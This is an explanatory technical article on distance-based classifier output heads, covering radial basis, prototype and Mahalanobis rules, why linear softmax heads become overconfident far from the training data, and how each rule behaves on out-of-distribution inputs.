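# Distance-based output heads: radial basis, prototype and Mahalanobis classifiers

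## Why linear output layers grow more confident far from the data

A distance-based output head, the final stage of some neural network classifiers, scores each class by how close an input lies to a point, or a cloud of points, representing that class. Most classifiers end instead in a linear layer, whose scores have no upper limit. The choice makes little difference for inputs that resemble the training data, but it matters more for those that do not, such as a picture of a shoe given to a classifier of handwritten digits, or a scan from a machine absent from the training set. A digit classifier has no output for "none of these", so the best it can do with a shoe is give low confidence. A linear layer often gives high confidence on such inputs, and this is the starting point of the case for distance-based heads.

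### The parts of a classifier

The feature extractor is the whole network up to its last stage. It takes an input x, for instance the pixel values of an image, and computes a feature vector z, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The output head turns z into one score for each of the K classes. In a linear head the score of class k, known as its logit, is

f_k = w_k · z + b_k

where w_k is a vector of weights and b_k a single number, the bias, both of which training adjusts. The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function then makes probabilities out of the logits:

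p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

The confidence of the classifier in an input is the largest of these K probabilities.

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, because the factor exp(5) cancels. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, separate two influences on these gaps by writing w_k · z as the length of w_k times the length of z times the cosine of the angle between them. The angle reflects how well the pattern of features matches the class. The length of z has no upper limit in this formula and multiplies every logit alike (leaving the biases aside), so two inputs with the same pattern of features get different confidences if one has a longer feature vector.

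### What happens along a ray

The best-known result on this subject concerns networks built with the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. With this pattern fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes a single affine map, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row v_k per class and a is a vector of offsets. The inputs that share a pattern fill a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. Because a network has finitely many units, it has finitely many patterns, so finitely many polytopes cover the input space. The same holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections, leaky ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling.

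Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The point αx moves outward along a ray from the origin and crosses from one polytope into another. It cannot come back to one that it has left, because a convex region that contains two points of the ray contains everything between them. Since there are only so many polytopes to cross, the ray must at some point enter one and stay there for good. From then on the logit of class k is

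f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

which is a straight line in α. The class with the steepest line overtakes all the others, its lead over each of them grows in proportion to α, and its probability tends to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens for almost every starting point x.

"Almost every" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, which together have zero volume. The theorem also requires that no two rows of V be identical in any region. If the two leading classes shared a row, the gap between their logits would stay fixed and the confidence would settle below 1. In the extreme case, every unit of the last hidden layer is off throughout a region, so V is all zeros and the logits stay equal to their biases. Hein and colleagues consider the condition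 very weak. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless the output is constant anyway, and they leave open how one could deliberately train a network to violate it in every region that extends to infinity.

To see how quickly confidence can rise, suppose that a classifier's three logits in the outermost region are α, 0.5α + 0.5 and 0. At α = 1 the first two logits are equal, so the classifier is undecided between those two classes.

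| Scale α | Logits | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 5, 3, 0 | 87.6% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 10, 5.5, 0 | 98.9% | 64.9% |
| 20 | 20, 10.5, 0 | 99.99% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 100, 50.5, 0 | above 99.99% | 99.99% |

The last column shows temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers. Before the softmax, it divides every logit by a constant T, which engineers choose on held-out data. With T = 5, the logits still grow linearly but at a fifth of the rate, so the input has to move about five times as far to reach the same confidence, and the limit is still 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, tested this on images of uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. Across four image datasets, mean confidence on this noise was between 98.7% and 100% for the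 plain networks and between 98.4% and 100% after temperature scaling. The plain network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had a mean confidence of 81.2% on its own test images and 99.5% on the noise.

Many current networks, especially transformers, use smooth activations such as the GELU instead of the ReLU, and the theorem does not cover them. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other. In *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), 14 of 15 small GELU networks fitted to the curve x² between −3 and 3 nevertheless grew without bound on both sides, because training had produced units facing both ways. This result is limited to one-dimensional regression and is not a proof, but it gives little reason to expect a smoother activation to fix the problem. Layers that normalise activations are an exception, because they keep the features,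 and therefore the logits, within bounds.

### Out-of-distribution inputs and AUROC

Scaled noise is an artificial test, and the usual tests take inputs from another dataset instead. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution, and OOD detection is the task of telling such inputs from familiar ones. An OOD input is called near if it resembles the training classes and far if it does not. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, separates the two by style. Its near sets differ from the training set only in what the images show, while its far sets also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, which holds small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects, and the far sets include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures. Other work, such as *Recent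 Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), sorts the datasets by similarity of meaning. Near and far are therefore labels for groups of datasets, not measured distances, and a far input need not have a large α. For example, a handwritten digit is a far input for a CIFAR-10 classifier, although its pixel values lie in the same range as a photograph's.

A detector gives every input a suspicion score, such as 1 minus the confidence, and flags inputs above some threshold. Because raising the threshold misses more OOD inputs and lowering it flags more familiar ones, researchers often compare scores over all thresholds using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged. This area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one (Paplhám,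 Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs usually get lower suspicion scores than familiar ones, as the theorem predicts for confidence on scaled inputs. Plain networks had AUROCs between 0.001 and 0.119 on the scaled noise used by Kristiadi and colleagues.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector can reach an AUROC of 1 even if its confidence on OOD inputs is 90%, as long as its confidence on every familiar input is higher. So a good AUROC does not mean the detector's probabilities are safe to act on.

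### Pixels are bounded

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to a bounded domain like this. It guarantees high confidence once an input is scaled up far enough, but the scaled input may be well outside the range of valid images.

In one experiment, 10,000 random noise images were each multiplied by the smallest factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). So confidence begins to climb close to the data. After the scaled images were brought back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% of them still received a confidence above 95% on every dataset. Valid images with absurdly high confidence are therefore easy to construct, but the experiment doesn't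 show whether a camera would ever produce one.

Some applications have an unbounded input. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that predict a disease score from a brain scan and a point in time, which has no upper bound. The predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed visits.

For ordinary images, there is considerable evidence against the simple claim that confidence grows as inputs move away from the training data. Pearce and colleagues point out that unmodified softmax confidence typically reaches AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 on standard benchmarks, far better than would be expected of a method that cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. They also doubt that magnified inputs are a sensible test, since it is not clear that a digit drawn with brighter ink should count as OOD. *Deep Neural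 Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found, across eight image and text datasets, that predictions tend to move towards a cautious constant as inputs become less like the training data. For a classifier, this constant is roughly the frequency of each class in the training set. The feature vectors of unfamiliar inputs tended to be shorter, so the biases dominated the output. The paper also reports exceptions, including adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network), and does not fully explain when this tendency can be relied on.

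These findings do not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens when an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, because unfamiliar photographs differ from the training data in other ways. But they do weaken the theorem as an argument for replacing the linear head on image data. Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as OOD sets. Softmax scores reached an average AUROC of 0.884. A density estimate fitted to the same feature vectors, which gives low scores to anything outside the training clusters, reached 0.926. They use the 4.2-point gain as an estimate of what the softmax loses through extrapolation and through training inputs that are themselves ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where the feature vectors of OOD inputs land among those of the training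 data and no head can tell them apart. This split assumes the density estimate is good, so part of the 7.4 points may come from a poor fit. Even so, on these networks a better head could recover well under half of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC.

Confidence alone is still far from reliable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, *RankOOD* (2025) lists its average AUROC as 0.803 on near sets and 0.778 on far ones. If confidence reliably fell as inputs became less like the training data, the AUROC would be higher on the far sets.

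### Closeness in place of a side

In a two-dimensional example, the feature vectors of one class cluster around (−2, 0) and those of the other around (2, 0), with a spread of 1 in every direction. If both classes are equally common, the best linear head puts its boundary on the vertical axis, and the gap between the two logits is four times the horizontal coordinate. At the centre of the right-hand cluster, the gap is 8 and the confidence is 99.97%. At (20, 0), where there are no training examples, the gap is 80 and the confidence is practically 100%. The gap depends only on which side of the boundary a point is on and how far it is from the boundary. Confidence is therefore low only near the boundary, and most of the plane without training data is far from it.

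A distance-based head keeps a centroid for each class, a point in feature space that represents it, and scores the class by how close z is to that point. One common score is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the centroid in units of the spread. For the right-hand class, this score is 1 at (2, 0) and about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹ at (20, 0), where the left-hand class scores even lower. Both scores can be tiny when a point is far from both classes because, unlike the linear head's probabilities, they don't have to add up to 1. At (0, 20), the linear head gives each class 50%, as it would for an ambiguous input halfway between the clusters, but both distance scores are practically zero.

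Hein and colleagues prove in a companion theorem that the class probabilities of a radial basis network, which adds up scores of this kind, get arbitrarily close to equal when an input is far enough from every training point. The theorem uses distances between raw inputs, but a head on top of a deep network measures distances between feature vectors. A shoe that the feature extractor maps to (2, 0) therefore scores 1, even if the shoe is far from every training input.

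## How a distance is turned into a class score

At (20, 0) in the two-dimensional example, far to the right of both clusters, the distance scores of the two classes are about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶. A classifier usually has to output probabilities, and the simplest way to get them is to divide each score by the sum of all the scores. The right-hand class then has a probability of almost 100%, the same as under the linear head. Both scores are far too small to indicate a match, but the division keeps only their ratio.

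Whether a distance-based head loses confidence far from the data depends partly on the rule that converts distances into scores. Most of these heads use one of six rules. Two push confidence towards 1 far from the data, one keeps it constant, two lower it to an even split between the classes, and one does not produce class probabilities.

In the formulas below, c_k is the centroid of class k, and d_k is the distance from the feature vector z to c_k. "Far away" means that z is far from every centroid. Whether an unfamiliar input x produces such a z depends on the feature extractor, not on the head. The same example illustrates all six rules. It has a single feature and two equally common classes with centroids at −1 and +1, each with a spread of 1. The input is at 10, which is 9 from one centroid and 11 from the other. Where no work is named, limits and numbers are calculated directly from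 the formulas.

### Squared distances

The division in the opening example amounts to a softmax over negative squared distances, with −d_k²/2 as the logit of class k. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used this rule, without the factor of one half, for networks that must recognise new classes from a handful of examples each. They also showed that the resulting classifier is linear in z. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

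−‖z − c_k‖² = −z·z + 2 c_k·z − c_k·c_k

The term −z·z is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, which depends only on differences between logits. This leaves the logit of an ordinary linear head with weights w_k = 2c_k and bias b_k = −c_k·c_k. If the squared distance is multiplied by one half, the weights are c_k and the bias is −c_k·c_k/2. The cancelled term is the negative squared length of z, the only term that depends on how far away z is regardless of direction.

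Far away, the head therefore behaves like any linear head, and its confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction. In the small example, the gap between the two logits is 2z, so at z = 10 the gap is 20 and the confidence is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Confidence keeps rising as an input moves past the centroid, away from the other class. It is 88.1% at z = 1, on the right-hand centroid, and 98.2% at z = 2. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2022), in *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning*, mapped the same effect with three prototypes in a plane, where confidence in a class was highest away from its prototype. They also point out that confidence depends on the overall scale of the feature space. With Snell and colleagues' version of the rule, an input at distances 1 and 2 from two prototypes gets a confidence of 95.3%. If every distance doubles, the confidence rises to 99.999%, although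 the relative positions of the points are unchanged.

Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) arrives at the same classifier from a different starting point. It fits one Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class and then applies Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a class proportional to the frequency of the class times its density at z. The logarithm of this product, leaving out a constant, is

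−½ (z − c_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − c_k) − ½ log det Σ_k + log π_k

Here π_k is the frequency of class k, and the covariance matrix Σ_k describes how widely the class spreads in each direction. Its determinant, det Σ_k, grows with the volume the Gaussian covers. The square root of (z − c_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − c_k) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's spread in each direction.

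Many applications use a tied covariance, a single matrix Σ shared by all classes. The term zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z and the determinant of Σ are then the same for every class and cancel, which again leaves a linear head, with weights Σ⁻¹c_k and bias −½ c_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ c_k + log π_k. Class probabilities from tied-covariance GDA therefore become just as confident far from the class means as those of a linear layer. Mahalanobis scores for OOD detection avoid this only because they are computed from the distance itself, without Bayes' rule.

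The equivalence also holds, in part, in the other direction. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, proved that a linear head assigns every feature vector to the nearest of K centroids, all equally far from the origin. Adding the same vector v to all K weight vectors adds v·z to every logit, which changes no probability. They choose v so that the shifted weight vectors all have the same length. This means solving K − 1 linear equations, which normally have a solution if z has at least K − 1 entries. Among vectors of equal length, the one with the largest dot product with z is the closest to z, so the shifted weight vectors serve as centroids.

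An ordinary linear head is thus already a nearest-centroid classifier, but its confidence does not reflect how close the nearest centroid is. Replacing it with a softmax over squared distances changes how the weights and biases relate to each other, but not how the classifier behaves on inputs far from every centroid.

The change of parameters can still affect training. In a linear head, w_k and b_k can vary separately, and training on unbalanced data tends to lengthen the weight vectors of common classes. Sharma, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition*, argue that the squared-distance head resists this because a longer prototype also lowers the bias of its class. Snell and colleagues found the rule effective despite its linearity, and suggest that the feature extractor can learn all the non-linearity the task needs.

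### One covariance per class

If each class keeps its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. Suppose that z = Ru, where u is a direction of length 1 and R is the distance from the origin. The lead of class j over class k is then

½ R² (uᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ u − uᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ u) + terms that grow at most in proportion to R

For large R, the first term dominates, and uᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ u is smallest for the class whose Gaussian is widest in the direction u. The probability of that class therefore approaches 1 as R grows. The centroids don't affect this limit unless two classes are equally wide in that direction.

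In the small example, if the +1 class has a spread of 2 and the −1 class keeps its spread of 1, an input at −10 is 9 from the −1 centroid and 11 from the +1 centroid. Dividing each distance by the spread of its class gives 9 and 5.5. The logits are then −40.5 for the −1 class and −15.8 for the +1 class, including a penalty of 0.7 for the +1 class's larger spread. The gap of 24.7 gives the +1 class a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹¹, even though its centroid is farther from the input.

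In this example, the −1 class has the higher probability only between −3.57 and 0.24. Any point on either side of that interval is assigned to the +1 class. At −5, which is four spreads to the left of the −1 centroid, the probability of the +1 class is 94%.

Bayes' rule is working correctly here. If an input at −10 must come from one of these two Gaussians, it almost certainly comes from the wide one, because a draw 9 spreads from the mean is far rarer than one at 5.5. But the formula has no term for inputs that come from neither Gaussian, as OOD inputs do.

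Far enough from the centroids, even a small difference in spread determines which class wins. With spreads of 1 and 1.05, the wider +1 class wins for inputs below about −41. The spreads are estimated from training examples near the centroids. An error of a few per cent in these estimates hardly affects familiar inputs, but it can determine which class gets a confidence near 1 when the input is far away.

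### Unsquared distances

Using the plain distance as the score, with −d_k as the logit, prevents the cancellation. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) builds its isotropy maximisation loss on this rule, with one learned prototype per class. A 2020 follow-up with the same main title gives one reason for not squaring as the equivalence between squared distances and a linear model. It also reports that squared distances made training less stable and gave worse OOD detection when training did succeed. Sharma and colleagues note that squared and unsquared distances give the same decision boundaries, because the nearest prototype is the same in both cases.

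The confidence, however, now has a ceiling. By the triangle inequality, going from z to c_j directly is never longer than going by way of c_k:

d_j ≤ d_k + ‖c_j − c_k‖

Class k can therefore lead class j by at most the distance between their centroids, wherever z is. Putting these largest possible gaps into the softmax gives

p_k ≤ 1 / (1 + the sum over all other classes j of exp(−‖c_j − c_k‖))

In the small example the centroids are 2 apart, so the confidence cannot exceed 88.1%. At +1 and everywhere to its right, the distances to the two centroids differ by exactly 2, so the confidence stays at 88.1%, even at a million.

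With more than one feature, the limiting probabilities depend on the direction of z. Write z = Ru, where u is a unit vector. For large R, the distance to c_k is R − u·c_k plus a remainder that shrinks to zero. R is the same for every class, so it cancels and leaves a softmax over u·c_k. Far from the centroids, the probabilities therefore approach those of a linear head with weights c_k and no biases, applied to u. For centroids at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the probability of the class at (1, 0) approaches 88.1% along the positive horizontal axis, 73.1% at 60 degrees to it and 50% straight up.

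Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, observed this in a toy experiment with two-dimensional inputs, ten classes and a small network. Their confidence map shows regions that extend to infinity, separated by decision boundaries. Confidence is constant within each region, which they call "uniform", though the term does not mean equal to 1/K here. They conclude that the softmax undoes the distance constraint that the logits were meant to impose.

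The ceiling on confidence can also be too high to matter. Two centroids that are 10 apart allow a confidence of up to 99.995%. Multiplying every distance by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax has the same effect as moving the centroids apart. The isotropy maximisation loss uses such a constant only during training.

*Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021) rescales both feature vectors and prototypes to a length of 1. No distance can then exceed 2, so without a scale factor the scores of any two classes can differ by at most 2, and with ten classes the confidence cannot exceed about 45%. Rescaling also discards the length of the feature vector. A vector a thousand times longer than any in the training data gets the same scores as a short one in the same direction, so only the angle to the prototypes can show that an input is unfamiliar.

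### Inverse powers of the distance

Another group of heads turns each distance into a score by raising it to a negative power:

p_k = d_k⁻ⁿ / (d_1⁻ⁿ + … + d_K⁻ⁿ)

Kim and colleagues proposed this rule in place of the softmax over squared distances, with the exponent n learned during training. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) fix the exponent and use the rule as a general replacement for the usual output layer, in both language models and image classifiers.

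The formula is the same as a softmax with logits −n log d_k, so the logit of class k exceeds that of class j by n log(d_j / d_k). By the triangle inequality, the ratio d_j / d_k is at most 1 + ‖c_j − c_k‖ / d_k. As z moves away, d_k grows while the distance between the centroids stays fixed. All the ratios therefore approach 1, the differences between logits approach 0, and the probability of every class approaches 1/K. In the small example with n = 2, the confidence at 10 is 121 / (121 + 81), or 59.9%, and at 100 it is 51.0%.

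The behaviour near the data also differs. Kim and colleagues prove that the probability of a class tends to 1 as z approaches that class's prototype and to 0 as z approaches the prototype of any other class. Confidence in a class is therefore highest at its prototype.

Under this rule, confidence falls slowly with distance, at a rate that depends on the exponent n. The lead of one class over another is at most n times the distance between their centroids divided by d_k, so raising n from 2 to 20 makes the same fall in confidence happen about ten times farther out. Baek and colleagues set n to 1 in their small models and suggest roughly the square root of the number of dimensions for larger ones. They reason that distances between random points in D dimensions differ by a fraction of about 1/√D, and that an exponent of about √D keeps these differences visible in the probabilities. For a small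 version of the language model GPT-2, with 768 features, this gives n = 28. In the one-feature example, n = 28 would give a confidence of 99.6% at 10 and 64% at 100. These percentages do not carry over to 768 dimensions, but they show that confidence may get close to its limit of 1/K only at very large distances.

The rule also has no length scale of its own. With n = 2, an input at distances 1 and 2 from two prototypes gets a confidence of 80%, and so does one at distances 2 and 4. An input therefore counts as far only relative to the spacing of the centroids, regardless of how tightly the training examples cluster around them.

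Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* that, with ordinary distance, probabilities stay the same if feature vectors and prototypes grow together, but not if only the feature vectors grow. This is why confidence can fall far from the prototypes. The paper also tests other distances in the same rule, including cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between z and the prototype. Lengthening z does not change this angle, so confidence stays constant along any ray from the origin instead of falling to 1/K. Cosine distance also gave the best balance of accuracy and energy use in the paper's image experiments. A head can therefore use the inverse-power formula and do well on accuracy without becoming less confident far from the prototypes.

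The link between inverse powers and probability densities helps explain why the first two rules become so confident. Kim and colleagues show that Bayes' rule gives the n = 2 rule when the classes are equally common and have Cauchy densities, in the limit as those densities become very narrow. A Cauchy density falls off roughly as 1/d², much more slowly than a Gaussian. At distances of 9 and 11, two narrow Cauchy densities differ by a factor of about 1.5, while two Gaussian densities with a spread of 1 differ by a factor of nearly 500 million. With equally common classes, the class probabilities differ by the same factor. GDA's extreme confidence far from the data therefore comes from the assumed shape of the Gaussian's tails, which can't be checked there because there are no examples.

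To show one advantage of their head, Baek and colleagues use a toy problem with five points, each its own class. Their head isolates a point surrounded by the other four, and a linear layer fails to. This has less to do with distance than it seems, because their formula for the linear layer leaves out the biases. A softmax over squared distances is a linear head with biases, and it handles this arrangement because the middle point is nearest to its own centroid.

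### Kernel values as logits

A kernel value is a score that is 1 at the centroid and falls to 0 with distance, usually exp(−d_k² / (2σ²)), where the length scale σ sets how fast it falls. Dividing each kernel value by the sum over all classes gives the softmax over squared distances, whose confidence tends to 1 far from the centroids. If the kernel values are instead used as logits, the softmax exponentiates them again, and each class probability approaches 1/K far from the centroids because the kernel values all approach 0. In the small example with σ = 1, an input at 10 has kernel values of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 5 × 10⁻²⁷, and the confidence is 50.0%.

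Without further adjustment, this rule would be underconfident close to the centroids. Kernel values lie between 0 and 1, so no logit can lead another by more than 1. At the +1 centroid the confidence is only 70.4%, and with ten widely separated classes it would be 23.2% even for a perfect match. Radial basis networks solve this by giving each kernel a learned weight. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, every one of the N training inputs x_l is the centre of a kernel, and the logit of class k is

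f_k(x) = a_k1 exp(−γ‖x − x_1‖²) + … + a_kN exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²)

The constant γ plays the role of 1/(2σ²), and the weights a_kl may be large and of either sign. Their theorem states how far from the data an input must be before the probabilities are nearly equal. Write r for the distance from x to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all N kernels, and call the largest of these sums A. If

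r² ≥ (1/γ) log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K.

This holds because each kernel value at x is at most exp(−γr²), so the logits of two classes differ by at most A exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this bound no larger than log(1 + Kε). The exponentiated logits in the softmax therefore differ by a factor of at most 1 + Kε. Each class probability is then at most (1 + Kε)/K = 1/K + ε and at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)) ≥ 1/K − ε.

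For example, with K = 10, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and A = 100, the required distance is about 2.64, or 3.7 length scales. Beyond it, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%. The weights have little effect on this distance because A appears inside a logarithm under a square root. Raising A from 100 to 10,000 increases the distance from 2.64 to 3.40. The length scale matters much more, since making σ ten times larger, which lowers γ to 0.01, makes the required distance ten times larger.

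Hein and colleagues describe the qualitative result as already known, although they could not find a reference for it. They state it for a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, but the proof doesn't depend on training and uses no property of the centres except their distances from x. It therefore also applies to a head that measures distances from a feature vector z to a set of centroids, provided that z, rather than x, is far from the centroids. Hein and colleagues called a comparable result for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

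An even split also does not show why the prediction is uncertain. At z = 0, halfway between the two classes, the confidence is 50% because the input is ambiguous. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlap in the data, and more data would not remove it. At z = 10, the confidence is 50% because the training data contained nothing like the input. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Someone who receives only the class probabilities cannot tell whether the input is a borderline case or belongs to neither class.

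### Scores that do not have to sum to one

The simplest way to keep this information is to leave out the normalisation. The largest kernel value is 0.61 at z = 0 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ at z = 10, so it separates the ambiguous input from the distant one. Hess and colleagues propose a score of this kind, exp(−d_k²) for each class. They point out that an outlier can score close to 0 for every class because the scores do not form a probability vector.

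Padhy and colleagues get a similar effect by training K separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class against all the others. Their distance-based version gives class k the score

2 / (1 + exp(d_k))

which is 1 at the centroid and falls to 0 with distance. (The formula as printed in the paper has a minus sign before the distance, which would make the score rise with distance, but the accompanying text describes the falling version.) In the small example, the two scores at 10 are about 0.0002 and 0.00003, so the answer to both questions is no. In their toy experiment, this rule concentrated high confidence around the training data, while the softmax over the same distances spread it out to infinity.

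Other heads use the smallest distance to any centroid, or the total density of the fitted Gaussians. If all classes share one length scale, the largest kernel value is a decreasing function of the smallest distance, so the two rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. With a separate covariance for each class, the unnormalised density remains informative even where Bayes' rule fails. In the example with spreads of 1 and 2, the density at −10 is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the +1 class and about 10⁻¹⁸ for the −1 class. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives near certainty for the +1 class, but both are much smaller than is typical of the training data.

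An unnormalised score needs a threshold, which the head does not supply. Engineers usually set it using familiar inputs held out from training. In the small example, a limit of 1.96 on the smallest distance would flag at most 5% of familiar inputs, along with everything beyond 2.96 in either direction. A threshold chosen this way fixes the false-alarm rate but does not show how many OOD inputs will be missed, since that depends on where their feature vectors fall.

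The size of the score can also mislead when there are many features. Suppose a class has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from a training example to its own centroid then averages 512, so a kernel with σ = 1 gives an ordinary member of the class a value of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹². In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, this value would round to zero, and so would the value for an OOD input. A head with many features therefore needs a length scale that grows with the square root of the number of features, or it has to use the distances directly.

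Even with a sensible length scale, a kernel value of 0.6 does not mean that the classifier is right 60% of the time, and it cannot replace a class probability in an expected-loss calculation. A low value can come from an unfamiliar input or from a familiar one that the network misclassifies. Padhy and colleagues found that their distance-based yes-or-no scores had a poor AUROC on OOD inputs for this reason. One option is to use two outputs, a normalised one to choose between classes and an unnormalised one to decide whether any class applies.

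A head can also use the unnormalised score to adjust the probabilities. If it multiplies all its logits by a number that is close to 1 among the training data and falls to 0 elsewhere, the softmax becomes uniform far from the data, as long as the multiplier falls faster than the logits grow. In the small example, multiplying by the largest kernel value would reduce the linear head's gap of 20 at z = 10 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which leaves each class at 50%. *Density-Softmax* (2023) combines a density estimate with the softmax for the same purpose. On toy data, its uncertainty was 0 for training points and 1 for OOD points, while SNGP, an earlier method with the same aim, still had an uncertainty of 0 on around half of the OOD points. Toy data are an easy case because estimating a density is much harder with hundreds of features than with a few.

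The table below lists the six rules with their values in the small example. The values are confidences in percent, except in the last row, which gives the largest kernel value. The row for one covariance per class uses a spread of 2 for the +1 class and inputs at −1 and −10.

| Rule | Score of class k | At a centroid | At 10 | Far from all centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over squared distances, or GDA with tied covariance | logit −d_k²/2 | 88.1% | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Tends to 1 |
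| GDA with one covariance per class | logit equal to log density plus log frequency | 76.7% | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹¹, for the farther centroid | Tends to 1 for the widest class |
| Softmax over unsquared distances | logit −d_k | 88.1% | 88.1% | Levels off below 1, depending on direction |
| Inverse powers, n = 2 | d_k⁻², divided by the sum | 100% | 59.9% | Tends to 1/K |
| Kernel values as logits | logit exp(−d_k²/2) | 70.4% | 50.0% | Tends to 1/K |
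| Unnormalised kernel value | exp(−d_k²/2) | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Tends to 0, but is not a class probability |

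## Radial basis output layers and deterministic uncertainty quantification

In 1988, David Broomhead and David Lowe introduced the radial basis function (RBF) network, which has one layer of kernel units followed by a linear output. Each class score is a weighted sum of kernel values, as in the version that Hein and colleagues analyse. The kernels can be centred on a sample of the training inputs, or on cluster centres found by an algorithm such as k-means, so the network does not need a kernel for every training input. Once the engineer has chosen the centres and the length scale σ, the scores depend linearly on the weights, so fitting the weights is a least-squares problem that has an exact solution and needs no gradient descent.

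The classical network measures distances between raw inputs, which makes it hard to use on images. A photograph shifted by a few pixels can be far from the original, and the number of centres needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with ten centres along each axis has 100 centres in two dimensions and a million in six, and an MNIST image has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. A feature extractor removes much of this difficulty. If it gathers each class into one cluster, the output head needs only one centre per class.

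### LeNet-5 and rejection by lack of data

LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten characters that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, had a radial basis output layer. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) describes it as the first deep RBF network. LeNet-5's output for class k is the squared distance d_k² between the feature vector z and a centre for that class, and the network predicts the class with the smallest output.

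LeCun's group trained the network in two ways. In the first, the centres were fixed. Each was a small black-and-white picture of the character, written as a list of +1s and −1s, so the network learned to turn a handwritten 7 into something like a printed 7. The loss was the average squared distance to the correct centre. If the centres could move, the network could reach a loss of 0 by putting them all at one point and mapping every input there, which would leave no way to tell the classes apart.

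The second way trained the centres too, and added a term to prevent this collapse. For an example of class y, the loss is

d_y² + log( exp(−λ) + exp(−d_1²) + … + exp(−d_K²) )

where λ is a positive constant. Habib Zadeh and colleagues show that this is the usual cross-entropy loss for a softmax over K + 1 classes. The real classes have logits −d_k², and an extra class, "none of these", has the constant logit −λ.

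With the extra class, the head rejects an input whenever its squared distance to the nearest centroid is greater than λ. In the earlier example, the input is at 10 and the centroids are at −1 and +1, so the squared distances are 121 and 81. A softmax over the two classes alone gives almost all the probability to the nearer one. With λ = 10, the extra class has a logit of −10, far above −81, and receives all but about 10⁻³¹ of the probability.

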